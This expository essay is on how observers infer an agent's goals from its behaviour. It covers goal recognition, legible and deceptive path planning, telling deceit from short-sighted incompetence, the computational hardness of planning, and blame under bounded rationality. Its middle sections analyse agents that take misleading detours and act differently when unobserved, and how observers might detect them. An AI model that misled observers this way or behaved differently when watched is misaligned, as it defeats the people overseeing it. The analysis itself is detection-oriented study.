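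Persiani and Hellström report that in block stacking and logistics, a plan's score can keep rising as loops of actions are repeated. This casts doubt on the score, because a person watching someone go in circles would hardly find the goal clearer. Persiani and Hellström did not test the plans on people.

An agent that plans for an observer must also work out what the observer will infer. In *Intentional communication*, van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues (2011) model a sender whose actions must both achieve a practical goal and lead a receiver to the right interpretation. They prove that the sender's and the receiver's tasks are both intractable without restrictions on the situation.

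### How people recognise inefficient motion

An experiment by Berkovitz and Parush, which Treger and Kaminka discuss in *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* (2022), suggests that people do not judge goals by efficiency alone, because they did not always recognise direct movements fastest. Thirty people watched a robot arm move towards one of two equally distant objects along 14 paths, from straight to strongly curved, and pressed a key as soon as they could tell which object it was. For each object, they were fastest on the path that stayed farthest from the other object. That path was the straight line for one object but the least efficient path for the other. Some direct movements took longer to recognise, and people were slowest on paths that partly overlapped with a path to the other object.

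Treger and Kaminka simulated the paths and compared people's response times with the point at which each method settled on the right object. The methods of Ramírez and Geffner, Vered and colleagues, and Masters and Sardina gave identical results, which accounted for 39 per cent of the variation in people's times. Dragan and Srinivasa's legibility score accounted for 5 per cent, even though legible motion is meant to stay away from the other object.

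A program that also compared each movement with a stored set of known paths accounted for 69 per cent. Treger and Kaminka think the participants had learned the paths during the experiment, which would explain why they hesitated over an overlap with a path that wasn't on the screen. This is plausible but unproven. The program received all 14 paths in advance, and the data come from one task.

The finding is evidence against efficiency-based recognisers as models of what people will believe. It is weaker evidence about whether the recognisers find the right goal, and on some curved paths they identified it sooner than people did. However, an observer who knows an agent's habits, such as always walking to the grocery store through the park, has information that these recognisers don't use.

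### When the movement is the goal

Movements that look like a poor route to somewhere can themselves be the goal, as when a dancer slides left, jumps and slides right. Schachner and Carey showed 128 adults a cartoon character making movements like these. When there were balls and boxes on the screen, all 26 viewers said the character was sorting the balls. When the character made the same movements in an empty space, 49 per cent of 102 viewers said the movements themselves were the goal. Most of those viewers expected the pattern to continue, so they weren't just describing what they had seen. In a second experiment, nobody said the movements were the goal when the character was asleep and a machine was pushing it.

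People have a good reason to leave until last the explanation that someone is moving for the sake of the movement itself. Any movement fits the goal of making exactly that movement, so the prior probability of such goals has to be divided among a huge number of patterns. Suppose one walker in ten is tracing a pattern for its own sake, and there are 64 equally likely patterns, so each has a prior of about 0.0016. If the walk is also the only efficient route to a shop with a prior of 0.09, the shop is about 58 times as probable as the pattern. The pattern becomes the better explanation only if the walk would be very unlikely for someone going to any of the shops.

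A movement, such as a wave, can also be a signal. *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication* (Royka, Chen and colleagues, 2022) argues that people recognise a signal by how quickly it rules out a practical purpose. A signal has to be something people rarely do for practical reasons, and repeating the movement helps. Inefficiency alone isn't enough, because errors, side errands and hidden obstacles also make practical movements inefficient. When Royka and colleagues added walls that explained an odd path, viewers' average rating of how communicative it was fell from 4.6 to 3.0 out of 7.

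Viewers also inferred an audience. On 95 per cent of trials, people in the United States who saw a woman repeat an odd hand movement said that someone else was in the room. The Tsimane', a farming and foraging people in Bolivia, said so on 79 per cent of trials. When she made an ordinary movement, both groups usually thought she was alone.

### The same path from deceit and incompetence

*Extended Goal Recognition* (Masters, Kirley and Smith, 2021) calls observations deceptive if they make the agent's real goal no more probable than some other goal. This definition doesn't depend on the agent's intention. The short-sighted walker isn't trying to mislead anyone, but its step to R on the way to A is deceptive in this sense if the observer assumes a noisy-rational walker.

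Now suppose that another walker knows both roads well and always sets out on the one that suggests the wrong destination. This walker goes to R when heading for A and never does when heading for B, exactly like the short-sighted one. If d is the prior probability of such a deceiver, and all other walkers are noisy-rational, the probability of A after the step to R is

0.119 + 0.881d

This is the earlier formula for short sight, with d in place of m. Both explanations give the path the same probability, so an observer can't tell them apart from the path. If short sight has a prior of 0.2 and deceit a prior of 0.05, the odds stay at four to one in favor of short sight after the step, even if the observer later learns that the walker was going to A. Turning back at R, which looked like an honest correction in an earlier section, could also be part of the deception. An observer can use the rationality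 measure to detect that a path is odd, but not to identify the cause.

Possible deceit also makes efficient behaviour weaker evidence of a goal. In *Deceptive Path Planning*, Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025) analyse a game in which one player moves towards one of two goals, while an observer must divide resources between the goals without knowing which is real. If the mover always took a misleading route, the observer could infer that the other goal was real. At equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, the mover therefore mixes direct and indirect paths at random, so a single path of either kind is weak evidence of the mover's goal.

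### What can separate them

An observer can learn more by checking whether the detour depends on being watched. Suppose the deceiver plans like a noisy-rational walker when it believes nobody is watching. It then goes through R on a trip to A with probability 0.119, while the short-sighted walker still does so every time. One such trip through R therefore raises the odds of short sight over deceit from 4:1 to about 34:1, and one trip by the other road rules out short sight. The test requires the walker to believe that nobody is watching, which is hard to arrange if the walker suspects a test.

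The evidence for this sign is indirect. Royka and colleagues found that people connect odd movements with an audience, but they studied signals and did not check whether misleading detours stop in private. A detour that appears only when someone is watching could also be helpful, like the wide reach for the glass. The sign separates behaviour meant for an observer from incompetence, but the observer still has to work out whether the agent meant to inform or mislead.

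Detours that always favour the same false goal are a less useful sign. They are unlikely to be random slips, but the short-sighted walker's mistakes on the way to A also point to B every time. Changing the map would make the pattern more informative. If the winding stretch moved to the other road, short sight would no longer lead the walker towards R, but someone who wanted to suggest B would still have a reason to go there. A deceiver may also vary the detours, as in the game, so the lack of a pattern doesn't establish honesty. This sign has had little testing. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) notes that goal recognisers typically judge one episode at a time, and that existing methods don't consider an observer who adapts over repeated encounters.

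A deceiver also has a reason to stop taking a detour once it no longer misleads the observer. Rostobaya and colleagues show that if the observer already knows the goal, the mover's best choice in their game is a shortest path. An incompetent planner gains nothing from the detour, so it should keep making the same mistake after the observer learns the goal. The paper supports this prediction with a model and numerical experiments, not observations of people. A short-sighted agent also improves when it gets close enough to see the whole route, so a switch to a shorter route is evidence of deceit only if it follows a change in what the agent thinks the observer knows.

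### Biases in reading misleading paths

Human observers may misread a path even when they see all of it. Masters and colleagues model three known weaknesses: people favour evidence that fits what they already believe, notice only some of what happens, and forget. Forgetting the start of a journey especially hurts an observer who relies on wasted cost.

In one of their simulations, an agent zigzags between two goals and then arrives at a third. On arrival, an ordinary cost-based recogniser ranks the third goal first, with a probability of 0.49, but the version with confirmation bias still gives 0.96 to the goal the agent approached first. The biased version uses each step's result as the prior for the next and also rescores the whole remembered path every time, so it counts early steps repeatedly. This is a reasoning error, though possibly a realistic one. The simulation had no human participants,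 but Masters and colleagues note that people in Vered and colleagues' experiment also ruled out goals too quickly, settled on one too soon and kept believing in it.

People are also good at finding a purpose for strange behaviour. In a control study, Royka and colleagues asked viewers to explain odd paths in a setting where communication was unlikely, and found no clear link between how odd a path was and how hard it was to explain. An observer who can think of a purpose for almost any path may mistake a planning error for a deliberate detour.

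## When a hard problem excuses a bad plan

An observer who has ruled out deceit can still misjudge a detour by assuming that the better route was easy to find. Suppose a woman has ten errands to run in town, in any order, and walks 12 kilometres when 9 would have been enough. The observer may ask whether the extra distance is evidence that she didn't want a short walk, and whether she is to blame for it.

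These questions can have different answers. Most people would blame a father who forgets to collect his child's medicine, because the mistake is easy to avoid, but few would conclude that he doesn't want the child to recover. The agent in the gem maze made its goal obvious by wasting its key, although a longer search would have prevented the mistake. Someone who takes the long way round for pleasure doesn't want the shortest route, but has done nothing wrong.

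### How quickly planning becomes hard

A person can run five errands in 120 orders and ten errands in 3,628,800. At one order per second, comparing them all takes two minutes for five errands and six weeks for ten.

A large number of possibilities doesn't by itself make a problem hard. Ten playing cards have 3,628,800 possible orders, yet anyone can sort them without trying more than a few. But finding the shortest errand route is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that always finds it and stays fast as the list of errands grows.

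Planning in general is at least as hard. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, studied a standard planning language in which a situation is a list of facts, each true or false. An action has preconditions, the facts it needs, and postconditions, the facts it changes. Just deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete, which puts it in a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be harder still. This is true even if every action has at most two preconditions and two postconditions. The problem becomes easy only under severe restrictions, for example if each action changes a single fact and never needs a fact to be false. Bylander argues that theories which require intractable computation can't explain intelligence, because no creature has time for it. An observer who assumes perfect planning is therefore assuming an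 ability that the agent probably has only on some problems.

In block stacking, the test task in several earlier sections, a small change in the goal can make the problem hard. Gupta and Nau (1992) point out in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* that it's easy to find some plan, since you can put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. This takes at most two moves per block, but finding the shortest plan is NP-hard.

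The difficulty comes from what Gupta and Nau call deadlocks. Suppose A sits on C and D sits on E, and the goal is to have A on E and D on C. Each top block is in the other's way, so one has to go on the table first, and the plan takes three moves instead of two. When many deadlocks overlap, one move can break several of them, and the hard part is finding the smallest set of moves that breaks them all.

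Even experts can't always tell how hard a problem is by looking at it. Gupta and Nau asked several prominent planning researchers how hard it is to find the shortest plan when the goal specifies the position of every block. Some thought it was obviously easy, and others thought it was obviously difficult. This case turned out to be as hard as the general problem.

### Easy to check, hard to find

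Someone who shows the woman a 9-kilometre route can prove that it is shorter than hers by adding up a few distances, but finding that route might have meant comparing thousands. *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance* (Franco, Doroc and colleagues, 2022) describes the same gap in a class of problems where a computer can quickly verify a proposed solution but no known method reliably finds one quickly.

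An observer who already knows the better plan only has to check that it works, so they can easily underestimate how hard it was for the agent to find. Research on blame suggests that this error is hard to correct. According to *Who is responsible?* (2025), people who know how something turned out can't ignore that information, and they overestimate how predictable the outcome was. A fairer test of whether a planning error was careless is how often people find the better plan without being shown it.

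Adding up the distances shows that the new route is shorter, at 9 kilometres rather than 12, but not that it is the shortest possible. Confirming that it is the shortest can be as hard as finding it was.

In some problems, even checking a plan is slow, because the shortest plan is extremely long. Gupta and Nau show that this can happen when blocks have different sizes and the table has limited space. A familiar example is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Ten discs take at least 1,023 moves, and thirty take more than a billion.

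Researchers haven't settled exactly when plans become this long. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*, examined planning problems in which every action has one precondition and one effect. For problems with six facts, and so 64 possible situations, a two-week computer search showed that the shortest plan never needs more than 39 actions. As of early 2026, nobody had proved that plan length grows slowly enough with problem size for checking a plan to always be quick in problems of this kind.

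### A missed plan as evidence about the goal

Suppose that an agent which doesn't want an outcome misses the good plan 90 per cent of the time, and finds it otherwise by luck. An agent that does want the outcome misses the plan with probability m, which is 0.05 if the problem is easy and 0.80 if it is hard. If the observer initially thinks it equally likely that the agent wants the outcome or doesn't, then

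P(wants it | missed the plan) = m / (m + 0.9)

| Problem | m | Probability of the goal after a miss | Probability of the goal after a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Hard | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.67 |

A miss on the hard problem is almost no evidence against the goal. It would take about 25 independent misses on such problems to match the strong evidence from one miss on the easy problem. An observer who mistakes the hard problem for an easy one, perhaps through hindsight, overestimates the odds against the goal by a factor of 16.

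On the hard problem, the observer learns more from a success than from a failure. The table probably understates this, because an agent that isn't trying would rarely find a good solution to a hard problem. If such an agent fails 99 per cent of the time, a failure leaves the probability that the agent has the goal at 0.45, while a success raises it to 0.95.

The observer often doesn't know how hard the problem was for this agent. If it was equally likely to be easy or hard, a miss lowers the probability of the goal to 0.32.

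Background knowledge can matter more than any of these factors. If the observer was already 99.9 per cent sure that the father wanted his child to recover, seeing him fail at an easy problem lowers that figure only to 98.2 per cent. The calculation does not determine how much to blame him.

### How people do on hard problems

In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) measured how often people miss the best answer when they have a reason to look for it. Twenty volunteers worked on eight versions of the knapsack problem, in which each item has a value and a weight, and the aim is to pack the most valuable set without exceeding a weight limit. They had two attempts at each version, with up to four minutes per attempt, and earned more the closer they came to the highest possible value.

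The volunteers found the best set in 37.4 per cent of attempts, ranging from 3 per cent on one version to 74 per cent on another. Murawski and Bossaerts estimate that random search would have succeeded about 10 per cent of the time. If those averages held for a new person, a miss would lower the probability that the person was trying from 0.5 to only 0.41.

The observer learns much more from how close the person came to the best plan. On average, the volunteers packed 97.4 per cent of the highest possible value, while a bag filled at random would have held 85.3 per cent. Similarly, a 9.2-kilometre errand route isn't the shortest possible, but someone who didn't care about distance would be unlikely to choose it.

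Murawski and Bossaerts measured a knapsack problem's difficulty by its Sahni-k, the number of items a person must choose correctly before the greedy method can complete the best set. The greedy method, the simplest way to fill a knapsack, takes items in order of value per unit of weight for as long as they fit.

For example, consider a knapsack with a weight limit of 10 and three items. One weighs 6 and is worth 9, and the other two each weigh 5 and are worth 7. The greedy method takes the item worth 9, after which nothing else fits. If one of the items worth 7 is chosen first, the greedy method then adds the other, for a total of 14, so Sahni-k is 1. People succeeded less often as Sahni-k rose, and a later knapsack study, *Not so smart?*, confirmed the pattern with values from 0 to 4.

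The versions that the fewest people solved were also those on which the average value was closest to the maximum. The correlation was 0.84, though there were only eight versions. So a problem can be hard because it has many nearly equal solutions, and then missing the best one loses little value.

People who found the best set often seemed not to know they had. When they tried the same version again, 31 per cent failed to find it. One would expect this if checking that a set is the best is much harder than adding up its value.

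The effect of difficulty extends beyond knapsacks. Franco and colleagues compared a knapsack task with a logic puzzle and a route problem. In the route problem, people had 40 seconds to say whether any route through 20 cities was within a given length. Such a route usually exists when the limit is generous and rarely does when it is very tight. The problems in between tend to be the hardest for computers. People gave fewer correct answers in this middle range on all three tasks. On the routes and the logic puzzle, where they could decide how long to spend, they also took longer than on problems with plenty of slack.

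Franco and colleagues' measure helps an observer avoid hindsight because it can be calculated from the description of the problem alone, whereas calculating Sahni-k requires knowing the best answer. But it gives the average difficulty of random problems with the same amount of slack, so a particular problem may be easier or harder than that average.

Their results also make thinking time harder to use as evidence. People spent longer on problems they were more likely to get wrong, so a long pause before a bad plan may be a sign that the problem was hard and the person seriously tried to solve it.

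### Where the excuse runs out

NP-hardness describes the hardest cases of a type of problem, and an agent may face an easy one. If all ten errands are on one street, the woman can visit the shops in order. The greedy method solves a knapsack problem with a Sahni-k of 0. The general difficulty of planning errand routes or packing knapsacks doesn't excuse an agent that fails in these cases.

A problem can also look harder than it is. In Sussman's anomaly, a block-stacking puzzle, C sits on A, B is on the table, and the goal is a stack with A on B on C. Early planning programs that worked on one part of the goal at a time failed on this puzzle, because finishing one part meant undoing another. But the puzzle contains no deadlock, and Gupta and Nau prove that without deadlocks a simple method finds the shortest plan. The method moves a block to its final position whenever it can, and otherwise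 moves a block that is in the way to the table.

The excuse is also weaker when a good plan is easy to find, even if the best plan isn't. Gupta and Nau's simple method never uses more than twice the minimum number of moves, with or without deadlocks. Slaney and Thiebaux's programs, described in *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world*, handle ten thousand blocks in a second and usually do much better than that limit. *Planning by Rewriting* (2011) cites their figure for the crudest method, which is to unstack everything and start again. This method uses about 1.22 times the minimum number of moves on problems of the size that paper examined. The difficulty of finding the shortest plan might therefore excuse an agent that uses 22 per cent too many moves, but not one that uses three times as many as necessary.

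Approximations that are easy to compute help only when coming close to the goal has some value. The agent in the gem maze gets nothing for opening one of two doors. In such cases the observer has to consider how hard it was to find any plan that works. In a small maze with a few keys, that usually isn't hard for an agent that can look far enough ahead.

Camara, in *Tractable Choice* (2023), describes a procedure that solves 99 per cent of problems within a minute but needs a year for the others. Someone without a year to spare could run it for a minute and, if it hasn't finished, settle for a worse choice. This person would make the best choice 99 per cent of the time. The usual definition of rationality in economics requires the best choice every time, so they wouldn't meet it, but Camara grants that the approach may be perfectly reasonable. A bad choice would then be excusable on one of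 the rare long problems, but not on the others, which the person could have solved within the minute.

### Blame and the cost of thinking longer

Someone who finds a problem hard can sometimes solve it by thinking for longer, so the observer may blame them for stopping too soon. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) sets out a formal definition, due to Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, that can express this. It compares what the agent did with each alternative:

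blame = δ × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

Here δ is how much the agent believed the alternative would reduce the probability of the bad outcome. The costs can include mental effort, time and danger. N is a number larger than any of the costs, and a larger N makes cost a weaker excuse. The agent's blame is the highest value that any alternative gives.

Suppose an agent believes it has an 80 per cent chance of locking itself out of a room, and that a longer search would cut this to 10 per cent. Then δ is 0.7. If N is 100 and the search costs 2 units, the blame for not searching is 0.69. If the search costs 90 units, perhaps because the building is on fire, the blame is 0.07.

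Awkwardly, the definition excuses someone who never considers that they might be locked out, because they see no benefit in thinking longer and δ is therefore zero. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* notes that the definition takes a set of beliefs as input but doesn't specify whose. An observer can therefore use the beliefs of a reasonable person in the agent's position, which would make a thoughtless agent blameworthy. But the observer then has to decide what a reasonable person would have known, without being influenced by hindsight.

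Thinking longer also doesn't guarantee a better plan. Murawski and Bossaerts found that people who spent more time on a knapsack problem packed slightly more value but weren't significantly more likely to find the best set. *Not so smart?* reports that so-called smart drugs increased the effort people put into such problems but lowered the quality of that effort.

A better criticism may be that someone searched badly. Murawski and Bossaerts' volunteers rarely removed an item they had packed early, even when it was a mistake, and their first full bag strongly influenced how close their final bag came to the best one. Emptying the bag and starting again would have taken little effort. The woman with ten errands might likewise have done better to sketch a second route from scratch than to keep adjusting her first one.

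People seem to care about how an agent plans as well as what it achieves. *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior* showed participants an agent's actions and the operations that produced them, and found that those operations affected how participants evaluated the agent. Outside the laboratory, observers rarely see these operations, so they have to infer them from the behaviour they are judging. *Who is responsible?* adds that people revise their judgements of blame when they get new evidence, but can be biased when they feel less need to justify the blame, for example when judging someone from outside their own group.

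### Standards for agents with limited time

If perfect planning is too much to ask, the observer needs another standard. Philosophers, computer scientists and psychologists have each proposed one.

The philosopher Christopher Cherniak, in *Minimal Rationality* (1986), asks how rational an agent must be to count as having beliefs and desires. He answers that it must take some of the actions that its beliefs and desires make appropriate, but need not take all of them. To show why perfection is too demanding, he considers a computer that checks a set of beliefs for consistency by going through every combination of true and false. Even if it could check each combination in the time light takes to cross a proton, it would need more than 20 billion years to check 138 independent beliefs.

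Cherniak's standard bears mainly on whether an agent has a goal. The woman can want a short walk without finding the shortest one. But if she crossed town after every errand, passing the other shops each time, it would be hard to argue that she cared about distance. The standard is vague about how many sensible actions are enough, and it does not cover blame.

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) offers a stricter test for computer programs. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better on average in the environments it faces. The test applies to the agent's way of planning rather than to each plan. Giving up after a minute, as in Camara's example, might well be bounded-optimal, and the occasional bad choice would then not be a defect. A lucky guess wouldn't make a poor program bounded-optimal.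 The test is hard to apply to people because nobody can list the programs that a brain could run.

Resource rationality, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths describe in *Resource-rational analysis* (2020), applies a similar idea to human thinking. It treats thinking as something with a price, so the best strategy is the one with the highest value of

expected benefit of the resulting action − cost of the thinking

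Suppose the woman walks a kilometre in 12 minutes. Always going to the nearest remaining shop gives her a 10-kilometre route after ten seconds' thought, while half an hour with a map would give her the 9-kilometre one. If she values each minute equally, the map isn't worth using, since 30 minutes of planning would save only 12 minutes of walking. A postal worker who walks the same round every day would make up the planning time on the third day. But neither of them has an excuse for the 12-kilometre route, because ten seconds' thought would have saved 24 minutes.

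Under this standard, the same route can be reasonable or unreasonable, depending on how much the agent would gain from a better one. The standard can also excuse too much, because an observer who is free to assume how much effort thinking takes can make almost any error look sensible, just as one who is free to choose the planner can fit any goal to any behaviour. The assumed effort therefore needs independent support, such as the search budgets that Jacob and colleagues estimated from chess games.

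People don't always seem to balance benefit against effort in this way. Most of the time that Murawski and Bossaerts' volunteers spent searching came after their average gains had fallen to zero. They may have been wasting effort, or they may have kept going because they couldn't know they already had the best set.

### What a record of purchases can reveal

Shoppers with a fixed budget face something like a knapsack problem, with prices in place of weights. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2021) note in *The complexity of the consumer problem* that this problem is NP-hard when goods come only in whole units, and they doubt that a person could solve it optimally. This looks like a serious objection to the standard economic theory that consumers maximise utility, a number representing how much they value each combination of goods.

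Federico Echenique, Daniel Golovin and Adam Wierman show in *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics* (2010) that no record of purchases could support the objection. They prove that any purchases that fit a consumer who maximises some utility function also fit one whose utility function is easy to maximise. *Complexity and economics* (2011), a shorter account of the result, specifies that the function is easy to maximise for every possible budget.

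Suppose a tent costs £60, and a stove and a lamp cost £50 each. With £100 to spend, a shopper buys the stove and the lamp, and with £60 she buys the tent. One explanation is that she values the tent at 9 and the other two items at 7 each, and looks for the affordable set with the highest total value. In a shop with hundreds of items, finding that set would be a hard knapsack problem.

She might instead rank any set with both the stove and the lamp first, any other set with the tent second, and everything else third, breaking ties in favor of more items. This ranking fits both purchases and is easy to apply, because she only has to go down a short list. The observer has seen only a limited number of choices, so a simple ranking that fits them can differ from her real preferences everywhere else.

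The ranking also counts an extra item as an improvement, and a condition of this kind keeps the result from being trivial. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024) explains that without one, a consumer who is indifferent between everything would fit any purchases. The zero reward function in Armstrong and Mindermann's indifferent pair fits any behavior in much the same way.

The theorem shows that an observer can't conclude from purchases that fit the theory that the shopper solved a hard problem. It doesn't show that shopping is easy or that real shoppers have simple preferences. Difficulty still matters if the observer has a particular utility function in mind, such as one with the values 9, 7 and 7. A shopper with that kind of utility function should sometimes miss the best set in a large shop, so a shopper who never misses it is probably using a simpler utility function.

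The theorem also applies only to purchases that some consumer could have made without error, so it leaves out the cases in which an observer most needs a theory of mistakes. For example, a tired shopper might buy one basket on Monday and another on Tuesday, each time choosing the one that was more expensive that day. No utility function that increases with every good fits both choices, because each day she could have bought the other basket and spent the money left over on more goods.

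A utility function that easily fits a person's purchases may be wrong, even when those purchases are consistent. Bossaerts, Ioannidis and colleagues write in *How Computational Complexity Can Restore General Equilibrium in Markets with Indivisible Goods* that people with the same preferences can buy different things because they put different amounts of effort into the hard problem of choosing what to buy within a budget. An observer who fits a separate utility function to each person could mistake a difference in effort for a difference in taste.

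Outside consumer choice, the observer often can't replace a hard goal with an easy one. If the woman has to visit ten shops and wants the shortest route, her problem is NP-hard even if other goals would also explain her behaviour. If the observer supposed that she just likes the streets she walked along, her route would be easy to choose, but no route she took could count as a mistake.

Computational limits can also visibly affect how an agent makes many connected choices under uncertainty. Camara considers people such as investors choosing among thousands of shares. If the investor treats income from every share as interchangeable, maximising expected utility is intractable unless the total utility is the sum of a separate utility for each share. (This assumes that NP-hard problems have no fast solution, as most computer scientists believe.) An investor who maximises some utility function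 in a reasonable time must therefore behave as if each decision had no bearing on the others. An observer might mistake this for indifference to overall risk.

An investor who does care about the overall result may do better by choosing in a way that fits no utility function. Camara proves, under a somewhat stronger assumption, that for many natural goals no fast method can both guarantee a fixed share of the best possible payoff and exactly maximise the expected value of some utility function. Without the second requirement, fast methods can guarantee at least half of the best payoff. An observer who accepts only goals that fit every choice exactly would then reject the investor's real goal, even though the investor had pursued it sensibly.
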